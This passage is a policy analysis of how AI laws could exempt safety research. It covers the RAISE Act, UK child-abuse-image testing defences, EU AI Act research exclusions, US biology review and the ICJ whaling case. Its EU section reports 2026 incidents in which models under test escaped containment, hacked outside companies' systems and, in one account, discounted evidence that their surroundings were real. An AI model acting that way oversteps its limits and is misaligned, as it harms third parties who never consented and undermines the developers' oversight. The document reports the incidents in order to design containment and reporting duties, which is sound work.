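New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires frontier developers to publish information about their models and report serious incidents, and it places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final amendments in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Section 1426 exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York State "to the extent" that they are "engaging in academic research" on AI models. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research consortium. California's equivalent law, SB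 53, has no such exemption, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

The exemption affects few projects, since the law applies only to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. MIRI estimates that 10^24 operations cost about a million dollars, so a university would have to spend around $100 million to train a model that large. A New Jersey university that trained one and ran it in New York would not be exempt.

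In a law with lower thresholds, the same wording would exempt much more, because it covers any academic research on AI. A professor in New York could carry out the training redesign in project 2 and publish the method. The exemption wouldn't cover the independent evaluator in project 3, because it isn't a university. RAISE still helps that evaluator because, like the July text of the FRONTIER Act, it doesn't count sharing a model for the "primary purpose" of evaluation as deploying it, whoever the evaluator is.

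A company could also use a university to avoid the law. Under an earlier version of RAISE, anyone who acquired all the rights to an exempt university's model became responsible for it as a "large developer", according to Baker McKenzie. The amended section 1426 has no such provision, and the Act now defines a frontier developer as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A company that bought a finished model from a university might therefore escape the duties, at least until it trained the model further. A drafter who exempts universities should restore the earlier provision.

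### Authorised testers in the United Kingdom

British law has a much stricter exemption based on who the user is, for people who test whether AI models can produce images of child sexual abuse. Making or possessing such images is a crime, and until recently the law made no exception for safety testing. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that developers could be prosecuted even if they had created the material only to check their safeguards. Testing a model for this before release therefore put them at legal risk.

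The Crime and Policing Act 2026 addresses this with what the government calls a Technology Testing Defence, which lets ministers permit particular organisations to carry out such tests. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, gives AI developers and the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes abuse images, as examples of possible testers. According to a government factsheet, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), ministers can also let these organisations possess models that offenders have adapted to produce the images, to study what those models do.

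Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which is not yet in force, makes it an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess or supply such a model, with a maximum sentence of five years. It provides further defences that depend on who acted and why. Staff of the security services and of Ofcom, the communications regulator, have a defence if they were carrying out specified official functions. Anyone else has one if they acted to prevent, detect or investigate crime.

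A small research group that ministers had not approved could try to use the crime-prevention defence. But it would have to prove its purpose in court after being charged, and the defence covers only the model, not any images. Few groups would take that risk, so in practice this work will probably be limited to authorised testers.

A closed list is reasonable here because the test material is illegal and harmful in itself, a handful of organisations can do the testing, and nobody has a legitimate commercial use for a model built to produce such material. Most AI safety research has none of these features. Project 4, which tunes a model for hacking ability, comes closest among the six projects because the tuned model would be dangerous if stolen.

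### When to name an activity instead of a motive

Vulnerability disclosure works as an exemption because an inspector can check most of it from records of what the researcher sent and whether the recipient could fix the flaw. A researcher's wish to improve security leaves much less evidence. An AI law could similarly exempt testing an existing model and reporting the results to its developer or the regulator. It could exempt the hacking project if the company tunes only a copy, keeps it on a sealed network, reports the results to whoever decides whether to release the model, and then deletes the copy. A company that did all this would get little commercial benefit from the tuned model, whatever its motives.

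Exempting an activity by name works badly when safety and capabilities researchers both do it. "Alignment training" is as broad a term as "modification of the standard execution path", since both describe techniques with many uses. An exemption for it would cover the honesty training in project 5 and a great deal of ordinary product work. The law would have to add conditions on what happens to the trained model. For example, it could let the company train and study the more honest version but require approval before selling it, which would make customers wait longer.

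Testing the motive instead would raise the same difficulty, because the company wants both a more honest model and a better product. If the law exempted only work done "solely" for safety, honesty training would rarely qualify. If it required only a "primary" safety purpose, the company could probably get an exemption for the honesty training and might also get one for the frontier-scale study in project 6. An official would have to decide which of two sincere purposes mattered more. Proving that a stated purpose was a pretext would be even harder, and companies would soon learn how to describe their projects so that they qualified.

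Knowledge of a specific misuse is easier to judge and is a good reason to withdraw an exemption. The ACE rule depends on what the exporter knew, or had reason to know, about how someone would use a particular item, not on whether the exporter meant well. An AI law could deny the exemption to a team that knows, or has reason to know, that its own company or a partner will use the results to train a stronger frontier model. The company in project 2 would fail this test because its redesign is intended for that use.

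However, every interpretability researcher has reason to know that AI companies read published papers, so a rule covering any foreseeable use by anyone would also remove the university group's exemption. The rule should therefore apply only to definite plans within the organisation and to transfers to a particular partner.

### What a list of approved users does to small and new groups

The ACE list of favoured users includes banks, insurers and hospitals but not universities, independent researchers or security companies. A bank in a D:1 country can receive an intrusion tool without explaining why, while a researcher there who finds flaws in banking software qualifies only if the work counts as vulnerability disclosure or incident response. The list is sensible for export control, since BIS wants to protect likely victims of attacks, but a list like this can easily leave out the people who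 do the research.

Small groups also suffer when their partners have to check who they are. One company told BIS that before communicating with a researcher, exporters would have to check whether that person had government connections, which would "chill" work with researchers and bug hunters abroad. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but considered this necessary to keep tools from hostile governments and expected the effect to be limited. A large company can do the checks, but it may find it simpler to stop answering people it doesn't know.

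Compliance costs are also harder on small groups. BIS estimated them at $2,520 a year. One commenter called that a gross underestimate, but nobody supplied a better figure. Even $2,520 is about 5% of a $50,000 research project, but it is a negligible share of a laboratory's $100 million budget. Bratus and colleagues predicted in 2014 that slowing software development through such controls would favour established companies over smaller rivals. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happened.

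If officials approve only groups with a record of good work, new groups also can't qualify, because they would have to do the restricted work first to build a record. A list drawn up today would probably include the big AI companies and a few well-known evaluators, but it would leave out a team that formed next spring to study a danger nobody had noticed yet. Approved testers may also hesitate to criticise a government that can remove them from the list, and a company on the list may not want to publicise faults in its own models.

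A drafter can limit these effects by using a list of approved institutions only for work that is dangerous whoever does it, such as the hacking project or research on the stolen or leaked weights of a frontier model. The university group and the independent evaluator could then qualify for the exemption by what they do, without anyone's approval. For work that needs a list, the law should state the entry requirements, set a deadline for decisions and let an approved institution supervise a newcomer's project until the newcomer qualifies on its own.

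## Exempting by stage of development: the research exclusions in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act exempts research mainly according to when it happens. Until a developer puts a model on the market, the Act doesn't regulate most work on it, whether the work aims to make it safer or more powerful. This makes sense in a law about products, because a model that stays in the laboratory usually can't harm customers. But in a law that limits development, the same exemption would exempt almost everything lawmakers wanted to restrict.

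In the summer of 2026, several companies' models reached real outside systems during security tests. European regulators are trying to determine whether the research exclusions cover such accidents. Their inquiries are relevant to any safety exemption, because a drafter has to decide which duties exempt researchers should keep.

### Three exclusions

Two of the Act's three research exclusions are in *Article 2*, which sets the Act's scope and which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces as amended in 2026. The third is in the definition of a general-purpose AI model.

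- Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models, and their output, if someone "specifically developed" them and put them into service for "the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it reaches the market or goes into service. It does not exclude "testing in real world conditions", and researchers must still obey other EU law.
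- Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping "before they are placed on the market".

Developers place a model on the market when they first make it available in the EU. They put a system into service when they supply it to a user for first use, or start using it themselves in the EU, for its intended purpose. A system is a model plus the software that lets it do things, such as a chat program or a set of tools. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended other parts of both articles but left these three provisions unchanged.

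None of the research exclusions mentions safety. The training redesign in project 2 and the honesty training in project 5 are both development activity, so Article 2(8) excludes them until the company sells or uses the resulting model, and the company doesn't have to explain its purpose.

The July regulation explicitly protects one kind of safety testing. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, except where national law provides a defence. A recital (an explanatory paragraph in the preamble) states that this exception includes legitimate "red-teaming and evaluation" to check whether a system complies with the ban. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. Without this exception, testers would have faced the same legal risk as they did in Britain, because the ban also covers using such systems. A general limit on AI development would require similar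 exceptions for many more kinds of test.

### Scientific research and product research

Article 2(6) covers only "scientific" research, which the Act doesn't define. Recital 25 contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the product is put into service or placed on the market. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) draws on the EU's chemicals regulation, which has a similar pair of categories, to distinguish the two. Under that regulation, scientific research uses less than a tonne of a substance a year under controlled conditions, while product research includes work such as scaling up a production process in a pilot plant.

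Matteo Pistillo, of Apollo Research, takes two criteria from this comparison, the scale of the work and its purpose. Interpretability research would normally count as scientific, as would training "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a fault, such as a hidden objective, to study it. Developing training methods that patch vulnerabilities in current systems would count as product research, as would getting more work out of AI chips.

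A safety exemption needs to separate safety work from other work, and this division does not. Patching a vulnerability is safety work, but it would be in the same category as making chips more productive. Pistillo's examples of scientific work include an experiment that used a lie detector in training to find out whether the model became more honest or learned to fool the detector. If the company in project 5 used the same method on a model it sells, its work would be product research.

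Pistillo doubts both criteria, scale and purpose. Scale is a poor guide because some pure science is enormous, such as the Large Hadron Collider, and the EU's data protection law describes scientific research without mentioning scale. Purpose is also unreliable, since general findings may later help someone train a stronger model. For example, the work on induction heads would have been scientific by any definition, yet engineers used it in designing the H3 architecture.

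### A research model that the company later sells

Suppose the company in project 6 trains its frontier-scale model to study alignment and starts selling it a year later. During the study, the model falls outside the definition of a general-purpose model. When the company puts it on the market, the exclusion ends and the company must comply, as *Recital 97* confirms. It would make little difference if the company had planned the sale from the beginning. Article 2(6) wouldn't apply, because science was never the model's "sole purpose", but Article 2(8) would still exclude the work until the model was on the market.

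An exemption that lasts until a model is sold would be useless in a law that capped training, because the training would be over by then. A regulator could block the sale, but the company would still own the model and could use it to help build the next one.

Companies also use their models internally before they sell them. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release. It is unsettled whether such use ends the exclusion, but Pistillo argues that it can:

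1. The Act applies to a company that puts an AI system into service for its own use in the EU.
2. To do much useful work, a model has to be part of a system that gives it tools and permissions.
3. Under Recital 97, a general-purpose model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service.

The main argument that in-house models fall outside the Act is that its scope provision refers to placing general-purpose models on the market but not to putting them into service. Recital 97 also exempts models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. But under the same recital, models with systemic risk, the most powerful class, should always have to comply. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that a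 model is out of scope because it stays in-house.

A law on development should state that the exemption for a research model ends when the company starts using the model for other work, rather than when it starts selling it. A company that uses an unreleased model to write code and run experiments is already getting much of the model's commercial value, and may also be speeding up work on its next model.

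### Research with a commercial model

If a university buys access to a commercial model and uses it only to study deception, Article 2(6) doesn't exclude the model, because nobody developed it specifically for research. Recital 25 confirms that "any other AI system" used for research stays under the Act. Recital 109 seems broader, since it would exempt anyone who develops *or uses* models for scientific research, but Pistillo points out that a recital can't override an article.

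The university might still build a system around the model purely for its experiments. Article 2(6) covers "AI systems or AI models", so Pistillo thinks the system could be exempt even if the model inside it is not.

| What happens | Does the Act apply to the model? |
|---|---|
| A company trains a model and only studies it | no |
| The company uses the model for its own work in the EU | disputed |
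| The company sells the model in the EU | yes, from then on |
| A university studies a model that is already on sale | yes, but most duties fall on the seller |
| A company runs new tests on a model that is already on sale | yes, because Article 2(8) covers only earlier testing |

In practice, the university loses little, because most of the Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the companies that supply them. The wording would matter much more in a law that restricted research itself. It would exempt a team that trained a new model from scratch for science but not a team that studied a model people already use, which would reward researchers for creating more models. An exemption for safety research should cover existing commercial models first, since those are the models whose faults affect people.

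### Models that got out during security tests

Between July and September 2026, four companies disclosed that their models had entered real outside systems during tests.

OpenAI was the first, in July. Its models escaped from a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Two OpenAI models powered the agent, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*. Andrš quotes OpenAI's later finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role.

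Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), its own account, reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. The account is not especially flattering to Anthropic or its models, even though a company has reasons to describe its own accidents favourably.

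Meta confirmed a similar case in August, which CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had accessed three companies' systems. Joana Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that the model found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the scope of the test.

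These tests resemble project 4, and a broad exemption for safety research would rightly cover nearly all such work. But the models entered the systems of people who had not agreed to take part.

### The Commission's inquiries

On 2 August 2026, shortly after the Hugging Face incident, the European Commission's AI Office gained powers to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control and cyber offence among the risks that developers of the most advanced models must address. By early September the Commission had confirmed its first requests for information without naming the recipients, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

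In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) revealed that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both had already voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the Commission's requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

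Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission could fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. On 6 December it was still saying publicly that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

### Whether the Act covers an escape

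Some lawyers think the Commission has no power here because the incidents happened during testing. Barry Scannell of the law firm William Fry told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to developing and testing models, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He considers it "a bit of a stretch" to claim that an agent's escape means the company has put it into service.

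An unnamed Commission official replied that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The incident affected some of Hugging Face's EU customers. Euronews reports that the Commission compares such a case to a virus escaping from a laboratory.

Scannell has the better argument on the wording of Article 2(8). The exclusion ends when a developer makes a model available or puts a system into use, and a developer has done neither when its model breaks into someone's servers. The exception for "testing in real world conditions" doesn't clearly help the Commission either. The Act defines a "subject" as a person who participates in such testing, which suggests that the exception covers planned trials outside the laboratory rather than accidents.

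The official's reading also has a practical weakness. If the Act applies only once a model has escaped, it can't have required the company to secure the test beforehand, and the company would learn that it had needed precautions only after they had failed.

The Commission has better arguments that don't depend on the escape. If a company was already using the model for its own work in the EU, then by Pistillo's reasoning the Act would have applied to the model before the test began. This could matter in OpenAI's case, since an internal research model played the largest part.

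Another argument is that the duties that come with selling a powerful model also cover internal research. The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how. Pistillo quotes the code's requirement that companies do this "along the entire model lifecycle", including development before release. Companies that sign the code agree to continue development only if they judge the risks acceptable. They must also report how they have used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Stanciuc reports that people familiar with the inquiry think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, even though the Act exempts research.

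These pre-release duties apply to models that the Act covers, so they fit a model headed for market much better than one its developer never intends to sell. A company could therefore have to take precautions with its next product but not with an equally dangerous research model.

Reporting has a similar gap. Article 55 requires companies to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable, but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did inform the AI Office. According to Bot Mutiny, however, experts who advise the Commission told it in October that many incidents may go unreported.

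### Exemption from limits and exemption from duties

The dispute arises because Article 2(8) both lets developers do research without permission and removes the Act's safety duties from that research. A drafter can separate the two by writing an exemption that lifts the cap on computation, the licence requirement or the ban on a research topic, but still requires researchers to contain dangerous models, report accidents and pay for damage.

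Biology already works this way. A virologist whose project fell outside the 2024 policy on dangerous research didn't need its special review but still had to keep the virus in the laboratory. Article 2(8) preserves other EU law, and hacking laws still apply when the hacker is an experimental AI system. Bot Mutiny reports that a nonprofit has sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law over the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

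The duty of containment should apply before the test starts. Anthropic's account shows that instructing the model is not enough, since its models had been told they were in a simulation. For project 4, the law could require someone outside the test team to try to reach the internet from inside the test network, and the company to close any route they find. If a test needs a live connection, the company could limit the connection to systems whose owners have agreed to take part.

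Companies should have to report an incident only if the model reached something outside the test. A successful attack on a practice target shouldn't count, just as the July text of the FRONTIER Act doesn't count deception that an evaluation was designed to elicit. But companies should report any contact with an outside system, even if it did no damage, because a failed attempt reveals the same hole in the containment. The Commission's guidance on serious incidents already states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

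Liability gives companies a financial reason to contain their tests. Suppose one test in 500 escapes and causes €2 million of damage to other people, an average of €4,000 per test. If better isolation costs €1,000 per test and prevents 90% of escapes, it avoids €3,600 of damage per test. A company that must pay for the damage will buy the isolation, but a company with complete immunity saves €1,000 per test by not buying it, and other people bear the loss.

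Fear of lawsuits could still discourage voluntary tests, though it would matter much less if the law also required companies to test a model before they release or use it. A safe harbour could protect careful testers from fines and punitive damages but require them to compensate anyone they harmed.

Duties can also act as limits if complying costs too much or if researchers need approval of their safety plan before they start. The duties should therefore depend on how much harm an experiment could do if it went wrong. The university group's feature study has no tools, targets or network access to misuse, so it would need almost no containment. The hacking project would need a great deal, although both are safety research and would be exempt from the limits on development.

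## Who decides what counts, and how to catch false claims

Someone has to decide whether a project qualifies for an exemption, and someone has to detect false claims that it does. The researcher, their institution, an independent board or a regulator could decide. The researcher knows the project best but has the most to gain from a favourable answer. People further from the project usually have less at stake but know less about it.

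The US policy of July 2026 on dangerous biology research uses the first three of these deciders in turn, which makes it a useful model for an AI law, though it has almost no track record yet. The government had until 18 October to set up the independent board, and research institutions have until 16 January 2027 to set up their own review groups (Baer, 2026, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects*).

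### How the biology policy divides the decision

Under the US government's policy, a proposal for federal money goes through up to four steps:

1. The lead researcher decides whether the project is dangerous gain-of-function research, or could become it, and signs a statement of the answer, called an attestation.
2. The institution attests that the researcher has classified the project correctly. A named official certifies the application as accurate, under penalty of law.
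3. If the project might be covered, an institutional review entity analyses its risks and benefits with the researcher. The entity needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest. If the agency is considering the proposal for funding, they also write a plan to keep the work from becoming dangerous.
4. A single independent review body for the whole government studies the plan and should send the agency a recommendation within 90 days. The agency then decides.

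A negative attestation states that the policy's restrictions don't cover the project. It ends the process after the second step unless the funding agency disagrees. The review body may audit up to 25% of negative attestations each year, chosen at random, but it doesn't have to audit any.

Researchers must keep checking a project's classification as results come in. If it may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, they must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

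The same penalty can apply to a researcher who merely fails to recognise an unexpected dangerous result. This encourages care, but it may also lead researchers to report every odd result or to avoid looking closely at odd results. An AI law should keep its heaviest penalties for people who knew their statement was false.

### Researchers and their institutions

Letting researchers classify their own work is quick and cheap. The university group could sign an attestation for its feature study in an afternoon. Self-classification is enough when a wrong classification would do little harm and somebody checks a sample of the claims, but not when a false claim could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

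An institution's check is useful only if the institution's interests differ from the researcher's. A university can lose much more from a scandal than it gains from one grant, so its reviewers have a reason to be strict. In an AI company, the reviewers and the researchers have the same employer and often own its shares. A strict conflict-of-interest rule would exclude everyone with a financial interest in the result, which would be most of the staff. A company's review entity would therefore need a majority of outside members. Inside members could still notice things that outsiders would miss, such as an experiment described one way in the exemption claim and another way in the product plan.

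An evaluator with only six employees can't find five reviewers on staff who have nothing to do with the project. The law could let small groups share a review entity or use a university's.

### An independent board or a binding ruling

A single board can treat similar projects alike because it sees all the applications. The biology board will include specialists in microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement, and it must publish its members' names. An AI board would have trouble finding members because many of the people who understand frontier training work, or used to work, for the companies they would be judging.

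The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, a government-run assessment of models could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors. The bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July would have large developers undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

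A regulator could also give binding rulings in advance, as tax authorities do for planned transactions. The company would describe its project and the regulator would say whether it was exempt. As long as the description was true and the project didn't change, the regulator could not penalise the company later. The biology policy has no close equivalent, so an unsure researcher has to attest anyway and take the risk. MIRI's proposed Research Controls division would at least answer researchers' questions.

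Advance rulings would help most with borderline projects, such as honesty training that might also raise general capability by several points. But a dishonest applicant could keep submitting new descriptions of the same project until the regulator accepted one, so the regulator should keep refused applications and compare them with later ones. It could also publish its rulings with commercial secrets removed, so other teams wouldn't have to ask the same question.

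All this takes staff. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that a review requirement "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity", so an understaffed regulator will either delay projects or approve them with little scrutiny. *彭博：AI測試駭入外部 歐盟擬正式查兩家* (黃, 2026) reports that the European Union gave its AI Office a 38-person enforcement team this summer. But the office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. In its second set of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, it asked how many incidents had occurred during testing and how many had affected the EU.

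### What would have to replace public funding

The biology policy is mostly a condition on federal funding, but it also reaches some private work. An institution that receives federal life-science money must look for privately funded projects of this kind and report them every year. Baer considers this one of the policy's most consequential features. The CITI Program, which offers research-compliance training, notes that the 2025 executive order called for a separate strategy for dangerous research without federal funding.

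An AI law for private companies would need substitutes for several parts of the system.

| Part of the system | How it works in biology | What an AI law could use |
|---|---|---|
| Occasion for the attestation | an application for a federal grant | the start of any project that would otherwise need permission |
| First outside check | the funding agency | a regulator with technical staff |
| Access for auditors | records kept under the terms of the grant | a legal power to inspect training logs, code and internal plans |
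| Main penalty | loss of federal funding for up to five years | fines, and loss of the right to claim exemptions |
| Liability for lying | the False Claims Act | a specific offence of knowingly making a false attestation |

The False Claims Act lets the government recover three times its losses from anyone who obtains federal money by deception. It also lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The biology policy tells agencies to make compliance a condition that matters for payment, so that the Act can apply. The Act usually can't apply without a federal payment, but an AI law could copy the reward for whistleblowers, since employees are often the only people who know where a project's results go.

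Penalties don't have to depend on grants. The EU AI Act, for example, allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The signed statement, the review entity and the duty to stop need little change. Stopping is easier in AI than in biology, because a company can save the state of a training run and resume it later.

### Whether 90 days is fast enough

The 90 days begin only when the board has received all the papers, and under the policy the board should meet the deadline "to the extent practicable". The researcher and the review entity must finish a full risk assessment before the 90 days begin, so the total wait is longer. A biologist whose grant application takes many months anyway may be able to tolerate this.

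An AI experiment can take only days, and its result often determines what to test next. If the company in project 5 had to wait 90 days before each of four rounds of honesty training, the delays would total almost a year. The models would also change in the meantime. If the computation needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it falls by about a third in 90 days (6^(−90/365) ≈ 0.64).

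The board also has a 30-day track, but only agency heads or their representatives can request it, and only for a declared health or farming emergency or for work critical to national security. A safety team that finds a dangerous fault a week before a release would need a faster track that it could request itself.

A 90-day review is reasonable for a new frontier-scale model, which takes months to plan and train. For smaller projects, the regulator could approve a whole programme at once. For example, one application might cover up to fifty honesty-training runs on a named model, with a cap on total computation. The regulator could also let low-risk projects start after ten working days unless it objected. Dangerous projects should need explicit approval, because an overloaded regulator will often fail to reply in time.

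### How large a penalty has to be

Suppose the regulator audits 25% of exemption claims at random and an audit exposes 60% of the false ones. A false claim then has a 0.25 × 0.6 = 15% chance of discovery. Suppose also that a company gains G from a false claim that succeeds. If the regulator discovers it, the company loses that gain and pays a penalty F. On average, the false claim is worth

0.85 × G − 0.15 × F

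If a false claim has a 15% chance of being discovered, its expected value to the person making it is negative only if the penalty is more than 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, times the gain. In general, if the chance of discovery is p, the penalty must exceed (1 − p) ÷ p times the gain.

| Share of claims audited | Audits expose 30% of false claims | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 32.3 times the gain | 15.7 | 10.1 |
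| 25% | 12.3 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

Nobody knows what share of false claims an audit of AI research would expose. It would probably be low if auditors saw only the company's reports and higher if they could read its training logs and internal messages. Doubling that share would reduce the penalty needed to deter false claims as much as doubling the number of audits would.

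The calculation assumes that a company loses its gain when it is caught. But a company that passed off the training redesign in project 2 as safety research would still know the better method after the penalty. When the company keeps the gain, the penalty has to exceed G ÷ p, which is about 6.7 times the gain at a 15% chance of discovery.

A cap on fines can make deterrence impossible at low audit rates. For a company with €20 billion in yearly sales, a maximum fine of 3% is €600 million. At a 15% chance of discovery, that fine deters only false claims worth less than about €106 million. If the company could gain €500 million by training a new frontier model under a false label, the regulator would need at least a 45% chance of catching it. If audits expose 60% of the false claims they examine, the regulator would have to audit about three claims in four. Since only a few companies train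 such models, the regulator could audit every claim of that size.

Using warning signs to choose which claims to audit also helps. Suppose 10 of 100 claims are false, the regulator can audit 25, and an audit exposes a false claim 60% of the time. Random audits would expose 1.5 false claims on average. If 20 claims show warning signs, 8 of them false, the regulator could audit those 20 and 5 of the other 80 at random, exposing about 4.9 on average. However, a company that learned to avoid the signs would have less than a 4% chance of being caught, so a good share of audits should stay random.

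Auditors will also accuse honest people. If 5 of 100 claims are false, auditing all 100 might expose 3 of the false claims but wrongly flag 5 of the 95 honest ones, so most of the accused would be innocent. The regulator should therefore have to prove that a company knew its claim was false before fining it several times what it gained, and the company should be able to appeal. Requiring this proof reduces the share of false claims that the regulator can punish.

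### Whaling in the Antarctic

Claims are hardest to judge when some real research is going on. The International Court of Justice ruled on such a claim in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

The whaling convention of 1946 lets a member government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research" and exempts this whaling from the convention's other rules. The government decides how many whales the permit covers, and the permit holder may sell the meat. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission, which runs the convention, adopted a moratorium that reduced commercial catch limits to zero. Japan dropped its objection to the moratorium in 1986 and started a research programme in the Antarctic the following season. The programme killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years, according to the International Court of Justice's summary of *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v.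 Japan)* (2014).

A second programme, JARPA II, began in 2005 with yearly targets of about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks. The commission's scientific committee could comment on the plan but had no power to stop it. Australia took Japan to court in 2010.

Japan argued that the country issuing a permit was in the best position to assess the research. The Court replied that whether whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception", and it expected Japan to show an objective basis for its decision. It then asked whether the programme involved scientific research and, if so, whether its design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated aims.

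In applying this test, the Court declined to define scientific research. It did not judge whether the aims were important or the design was the best possible, or try to find out what officials privately wanted. A government could have several motives and could sell the meat to pay for the research, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

JARPA II failed for several reasons:

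- The minke target was about double that of the first programme, although the two programmes had largely similar aims. Japan's plan gave little explanation for the statistical choices that kept leading to a figure of about 850. The Court found no evidence that Japan had studied whether methods that don't kill whales could replace some of the catch.
- For fin whales and humpbacks, the targets were too small. By the plan's own calculations, detecting a certain change in the age at which whales mature would take at least 131 of each species a year, not 50.
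- The fleet caught 853 minke whales in the first season but only about 450 a year on average, and 103 in 2012–13. It caught 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks. Japan blamed a ship fire and sabotage by activists, which the Court thought might explain part of the minke shortfall. But Japan never revised its aims or targets, and it maintained that smaller catches could still produce useful results. That suggested the targets had been larger than the research needed.
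- Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers. Neither dealt with the programme's aims, and together they used data from nine whales, out of about 3,600 minke whales killed.

There was also evidence of another motive. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency had told a parliamentary committee that the programme was needed "to achieve a stable supply of minke whale meat". The Court noted this but did not need it to decide the case. By twelve votes to four, it ruled that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, even though the activities could "broadly be characterized as scientific research". It ordered Japan to revoke the permits.

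### What Japan did afterwards

Japan said it would obey the Court's judgment, then designed a new whaling programme. The Fisheries Agency of Japan's *The Judgment of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) in the case* lists the Court's criticisms with a remedy for each. The new plan had a 12-year limit, a review after six years, an examination of non-lethal methods and a promise of more publications. It aimed to kill about 333 minke whales a year, roughly 60% below the old target, for a total of nearly 4,000 over the 12 years.

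Legal Planet's *Japan Removes Whaling from ICJ Jurisdiction* (2015) reports that the commission's expert panel found the proposal still did not "demonstrate the need for lethal sampling". In October 2015, Japan withdrew disputes about living marine resources from the Court's jurisdiction, which prevented another case like Australia's. Two months later, the American commissioner, Russell Smith, complained in *Statement from Russell F. Smith III* (2015) that Japan was restarting the hunt without addressing several of the reviewers' main objections.

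Japan left the convention on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next month, according to its foreign ministry's *Whaling in Japan*. Japan now hunts in its own waters instead of the Antarctic. *Understanding Japan’s Resumption of Commercial Whaling under International Law* (2023) reports a limit of 383 whales for the first commercial season.

The judgment reduced the killing of whales, but it came more than eight years after JARPA II began. Japan could also use it to write a more convincing application. An AI regulator that publishes its criteria should expect companies to use them the same way, so it has to check what a project does as well as its written plan. A company can't withdraw from a domestic law as Japan withdrew from the treaty, though it may be able to move the research abroad.

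### Signs of pretext in an AI project

The Court's test suits AI because an auditor can apply it without knowing anyone's motives. The auditor would compare the project with the safety question it is meant to answer.

Scale is the easiest thing to compare. The company in project 6 wants to use 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train a new model "to study alignment". Suppose it wants to know whether models become better at hiding their aims as they grow. It could start with models it already has, or train one with 20 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth as much. The company may have a good reason for needing a full-sized new model, but it should have to state that reason before training. An auditor should also ask how much of the computation is for the study itself. If 99.9% is for training the model and 0.1% is for alignment experiments, the research aims probably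 didn't determine the model's size.

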